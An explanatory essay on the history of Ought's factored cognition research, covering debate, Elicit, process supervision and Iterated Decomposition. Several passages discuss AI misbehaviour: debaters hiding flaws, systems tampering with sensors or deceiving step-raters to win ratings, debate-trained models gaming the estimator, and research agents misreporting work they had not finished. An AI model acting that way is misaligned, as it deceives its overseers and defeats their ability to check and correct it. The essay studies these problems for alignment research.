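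Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because an honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing. However, they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. The judge can't reject every long argument, since honest ones may be long and depend on every step. They concluded that judges could trust an argument only if it was small enough to search for a flaw or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument, and that this could limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

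*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the main later answer. One system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and a second, the estimator, only has to assign a probability to each. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim, and the process repeats until the question is simple enough for a human to judge.

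This removes the advantage of hiding a flaw. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, the estimator can give probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the true ones. The prover's objections then do no better than chance, and on average it gains almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the estimator can produce these probabilities with about as much computation as the prover uses.

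An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims don't have a large effect on the main claim. A 20-step argument that needs every step to hold is unstable. If the steps are independent and each is 99% likely, the whole argument is 82% likely to hold, but at 95% per step this drops to 36%. The method rejects unstable arguments whether or not they are true, which is safe but not much help to someone who has a correct one. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the co-authors found and fixed the error.

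Barnes admired the mathematics but didn't think it should change many minds about the original problem. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a shorter account of the method, she wrote that it didn't solve the examples she started with. Irving agreed that the practical question was still open and said most later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted future studies to test whether a method finds the right answer with very high reliability, not just whether it beats a baseline. Ought's result of 34 out of 49 beat its baseline but fell far short of that reliability.

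*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes an early attempt to train language models this way. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or into exchanges that conveyed nothing useful. They didn't learn to be honest, though honesty may be the best strategy in theory.

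## From experiments with people to Elicit

Ought published the film-review results in January 2020. That October, when it announced its next project, Ought wrote that it had finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019. The January report had suggested trying larger trees and more varied arguments, but no report of such experiments followed.

Evans (2020) summarized the results on the Alignment Forum in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Around 2023 Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in alignment discussions, asked in a comment whether this was Ought's final update. He thought the experiments weren't very conclusive, and wanted to know what had happened and what it implied for alignment schemes that rely on factored cognition. By August 2026 nobody had replied to him there.

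Ought still had money. In 2020 it announced $3.8 million in new donations, including $900,000 from Christiano and about $2.6 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy made the larger of its two grants, $1,593,333, in January 2020, and its *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020) still describes Ought as conducting research on factored cognition.

### Why the experiments stopped

Stuhlmüller came closest to answering Wei Dai's question in August 2022, when Ought took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that deciding whether the early experiments should have people factor their reasoning about essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts had felt about as hard as choosing the method. When an experiment failed, the team couldn't tell whether the method was at fault or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings "seemed brittle", and he doubted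 they would hold up in real use. Plans for a product made it easier to see which research was likely to be useful. A simpler reason, he wrote, was that the team liked building things.

Cost also mattered, since by October 2019 more than 60 participants were together working over 150 hours a week. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) argues that making good reasoning abundant requires machine learning because "human work is too expensive". Ought gave this as a reason for automation, not for ending the experiments, but the two reasons are hard to separate.

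Language models were also starting to look like possible replacements for the workers. In 2019 Ought had tested whether they could break down questions automatically, with 30% accuracy on the Complex Web Questions dataset. In a 2024 interview, Latent Space's *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, Stuhlmüller said that if the models had existed in 2017, Ought could have run the same experiments with them instead of people. Jungwon Byun, who had joined as chief operating officer in 2019, added that research helps people only when someone builds it into a product, and that Ought could do this itself.

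Ought never said that it stopped the experiments because factored cognition had failed. In October 2020 it called factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate "yet unproven", and expected to need something like them for AI to exceed human performance on hard qualitative questions. The decision to stop does suggest some disappointment, since better results would probably have kept the experiments going for longer. But a team that can't tell why its experiments fail has good reason to stop running them, whether or not the idea behind them is right.

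### From forecasts to research papers

Elicit began in 2020 as a forecasting tool. For example, someone predicting when a software project would finish could break the question into parts, attach notes and probabilities, and see what those numbers implied. Ought planned to have language models do more of the thinking over time, until they could suggest a whole breakdown of a question for the user to accept or reject.

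That December, in *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant*, Byun (posting as jungofthewon, 2020) invited people to try a version built on GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. By March 2022, Elicit's users were finding academic papers, asking questions about them and summarising their findings, according to Ought's *What Elicit looks like* (2022). Ought chose literature reviews because they were what researchers most wanted help with, and because reviewing already has well-developed methods. It still described Elicit's design as based on factored cognition.

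During the same question session, a reader asked for an example of how this worked, and Ought gave the question "Was this a double-blind study?" It splits into whether the participants were blinded and whether the researchers were. Answering the first part involves asking whether there was a placebo, then which paragraphs mention placebos, and finally whether a given paragraph states that there was one. A small model can answer that last question, and a person can check the answer by reading the paragraph.

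### The case for supervising the process

In April 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun set out Ought's reasoning in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They distinguished process-based from outcome-based systems, the same distinction Stuhlmüller had drawn in 2018 between internal and external supervision.

For example, a developer could train one network to turn questions into answers, or train separate networks to write search queries, extract relevant passages and summarise them, using human examples or feedback for each. Most real systems fall between the two. OpenAI's WebGPT, which answers questions by browsing the web, has recognisable steps but learned whichever search strategies led to highly rated answers.

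One argument for process supervision is that some tasks don't produce outcomes soon enough to learn from. A company can find out within half an hour whether a video kept someone watching, but it can take 30 years to find out whether a policy worked, which is too long to wait before correcting the model that recommended it. People already trust some things before they see results. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

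The other argument is about safety. Nobody can specify an objective such as "don't cause side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so trainers rate outcomes instead. A capable enough system may find it easier to get high ratings by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing what people want. Removing outcome ratings removes that incentive, but trainers still have to judge the steps, and a system could learn to fool them there too. Stuhlmüller answered that small, well-specified tasks are easier to test for such deception, and that smaller models are less likely to scheme unnoticed.

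Process supervision keeps the explicit, checkable steps of the 2018 programme. Stuhlmüller and Byun still called factored cognition "the fundamental problem to solve", since somebody has to break long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own. But their argument doesn't depend on trees with millions of workspaces, or on repeated rounds in which each new model is trained to replace a whole team.

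Dropping the repeated distillation also avoids replacing a team whose steps people endorsed with a model that may differ from it. If the system still works through the steps whenever it answers a question, people can inspect them, but every question then requires all of those steps.

### The objection from performance

Stuhlmüller and Byun admitted that training the whole system on outcomes could almost always improve its score on any single measure. If a developer starts with sensible components and adjusts everything to raise the overall score, the components gradually lose their separate meanings. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained as a whole had already replaced more structured ones and far outperformed them.

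They replied that better process-based systems would reduce the pressure to switch. They also suggested that an advanced process-based system might protect its own structure, because one component would review each proposed change and reject any that made the other components harder to understand. They conceded that this would work only for individual systems, and only if there was a fairly clear distinction between components with their own roles and those without.

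A commenter asked why anyone running such a system would include that rule under strong pressure to improve results. The commenter thought cost was a more likely advantage, since many robots could share one general-purpose vision network instead of each needing its own training. This seems the better argument, because it gives developers a reason to keep components separate even if they don't care about safety. But they could still train each component on outcomes.

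Stuhlmüller and Byun's best reply is that if early advanced systems cause trouble, people may want to switch to process supervision for high-stakes uses, but they can do so only if someone has already learned how to build process-based systems. That makes the research worth doing even if outcome training is ahead, though process-based systems may still not be good enough when people want them.

### Iterated Decomposition

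Ought's most detailed test of how to build such systems came in January 2023. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, warned that without better tools, outcome training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise". Their method was for a programmer to find and repair the steps that fail:

1. Split the task into a few steps that a language model can do.
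2. Run the program on examples with known correct answers.
3. Score the results.
4. Look through the record of each run to find the step that went wrong.
5. Improve that step, for instance by splitting it further or giving the model more context, and repeat from step 2.

For the fourth step, they built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a tool that displays every call to the model with its inputs and outputs.

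They tried the method on three tasks. In the first, the program had to decide whether a medical trial used a placebo and describe the placebo. In the second, it had to list the experiments in a paper, list the groups of participants in each, and report how well each group followed its treatment. In the third, it had to answer 100 questions from QASPER, a dataset of questions about papers on language processing. The baseline was Elicit's existing method, which picked the most relevant paragraph and asked a language model to answer from it.

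| Task | Test items | Baseline | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| List the experiments | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| List the trial arms | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Report adherence | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| QASPER questions | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The method was good at locating faults. On adherence, the baseline mostly erred by saying that the paper didn't mention the answer when it did. In all 51 of these cases, the program had picked a paragraph that didn't contain the answer. When the researchers supplied the right paragraphs, accuracy rose only to 77%, so the answering step needed work too. The final version selected several paragraphs and showed the model worked examples of good answers. The same approach then outperformed the alternatives on QASPER, which suggests that it was useful beyond medical trials.

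The placebo results give less support to the idea of copying expert reasoning. The researchers had noticed that they looked for a trial arm that received a placebo, so they built steps to do the same. Those steps contributed almost nothing, and nearly all the improvement came from asking about every paragraph separately and combining the answers. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94%, although it described the placebo correctly only 10% of the time.

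Reppert and colleagues' results give little support to the first premise of the 2018 programme, that small pieces of thinking can together match one person's long work. The programmer who designed the steps could read whole papers, had the correct answers and could see every failure. In 2018 the question was whether people who each saw little of the problem could find a good breakdown themselves. The steps were also simple, as the researchers acknowledged, even when a program made hundreds of calls to the model. The programmer kept the changes that improved the final score, so outcomes still guided the design, though they didn't train the models.

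### Elicit becomes a company

In the 2022 question session, Stuhlmüller named some risks of combining research with a product. Ought might learn nothing new about alignment from building the features users wanted most, and the best way to improve the product might be to use a larger model. He imagined that Ought would find it harder to make good choices about these risks if it were a for-profit.

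Thirteen months later, in September 2023, Elicit left the non-profit and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It raised $9 million in its first major funding round, according to Latent Space. Ought's *Elicit* describes the product as "incubated at Ought" and now independent. The Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023), published that July, records a further $358,000 grant for general support. FLI's 2018 grant had been for experiments with people, but the new one went to what FLI called a "product-driven research lab" that was building Elicit and arguing for process supervision.

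In August 2022, well before the split, Byun reported that more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit and about 10,000 used it each month. She wasn't sure whether anyone outside Elicit was still researching factored cognition. Stuhlmüller named researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind who were interested in it.

The founders looked back on process supervision in a 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*. Stuhlmüller joked that they had been "young and naive", but he thought events had largely supported their reasons for it. He described asking several AI research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, then asking how many they had analysed. Models responded that they hadn't done all the work. He blamed training that rewards convincing outputs, though one informal trial can't establish the cause.

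Elicit's answer is to have an agent write a short program that sends each part of the job to other agents. If the program specifies a check for every paper, every paper goes through it. Byun claimed that Elicit could apply the same process to 10,000 documents and that no other model could guarantee this, but the founders gave no systematic comparison to support this claim about their own product. Even if the claim is true, the guarantee is only that each step runs, and the model can still get a step wrong.

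Their views on checking have changed more than their views on structure. Byun said they learned from building ICE that reading every step in order is inefficient and doesn't scale. She preferred independent checks, such as whether a conclusion changes when the assumptions do. Stuhlmüller considered it "still open" how much people should check processes and how much they should check outputs. He wanted outputs to come with certificates of reasoning, or evidence that the right reasoning took place. A mathematical proof is one example, but he thought researchers had barely developed equivalents for less exact subjects.

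Some questions will still need a record of the process. If a model's answer is that no published paper refutes a claim, the reader can't check it without knowing where the model looked and why that search would have found such a paper. Stuhlmüller suggested examining the actions a model takes as well as the reasoning it writes down. For example, if it never opened a paper's methods section, it can't have assessed the methods properly.

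He was much less confident about fully breaking down a question like company strategy into formally verifiable parts. He called that "a much rougher prospect" than checking whether a model's claims are consistent.

The interviewer also asked about neuralese, reasoning that a model does in its internal numbers instead of words. Stuhlmüller said he hoped nobody would make it work well, and was surprised that attempts hadn't been more successful. He thought words might have a practical advantage because small errors in them can be corrected. A listener can recognise a slightly mispronounced word, so the mistake doesn't carry into the next sentence. Internal numbers have no obvious equivalent, so small errors could build up over a long chain of reasoning.

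### Language models as the workers

Recent models let researchers try versions of the 2018 ideas that would have been far too expensive with people. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs. They used 20 discs, for which the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model handled a single move. The model received the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one, but not the full history. The system sampled answers for each move until one led the others by a set number of votes, and it finished the puzzle without a mistake.

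Suppose each answer is right 99.8% of the time, mistakes are independent, and there is only one wrong alternative. Without voting, the chance of making a million moves without a mistake is effectively zero. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to be accepted, the chance of a wrong move falls to about (0.002/0.998)³, or eight in a billion, and the system would finish the puzzle correctly about 99% of the time.

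This is strong evidence that a very long task can be done in very small pieces when each piece is easy to specify. However, the researchers supplied the rule for choosing moves, so the system, like Elkins's prototype in 2018, didn't have to discover a method.

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) gave the model more control over how to break down a task. They stored a long text outside the model's prompt and let the model write code to read parts of it and send questions about those parts to further model calls. This is similar to Stuhlmüller's pointers, which let a worker handle a book without reading all of it. The method handled texts up to about 100 times longer than the model could read at once. But the main experiments used only one level of sub-questions, so they provide little evidence about whether deeper trees work better.

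Meanwhile, models have become able to do long tasks without anyone dividing the work into 15-minute pieces. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has found that the length of task models can complete about half the time is growing rapidly. Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution that the length they can complete 80% of the time is much shorter and hasn't grown as fast as he would like, and that Elicit often needs better than 80%. METR's tasks are largely software tasks with checkable answers, so they don't include the questions about policy or personal plans that interested Ought. The trend weakens the argument that AI needs factored cognition to handle long work, but not the argument that people need it to supervise that work, and longer tasks give a supervisor more to check.
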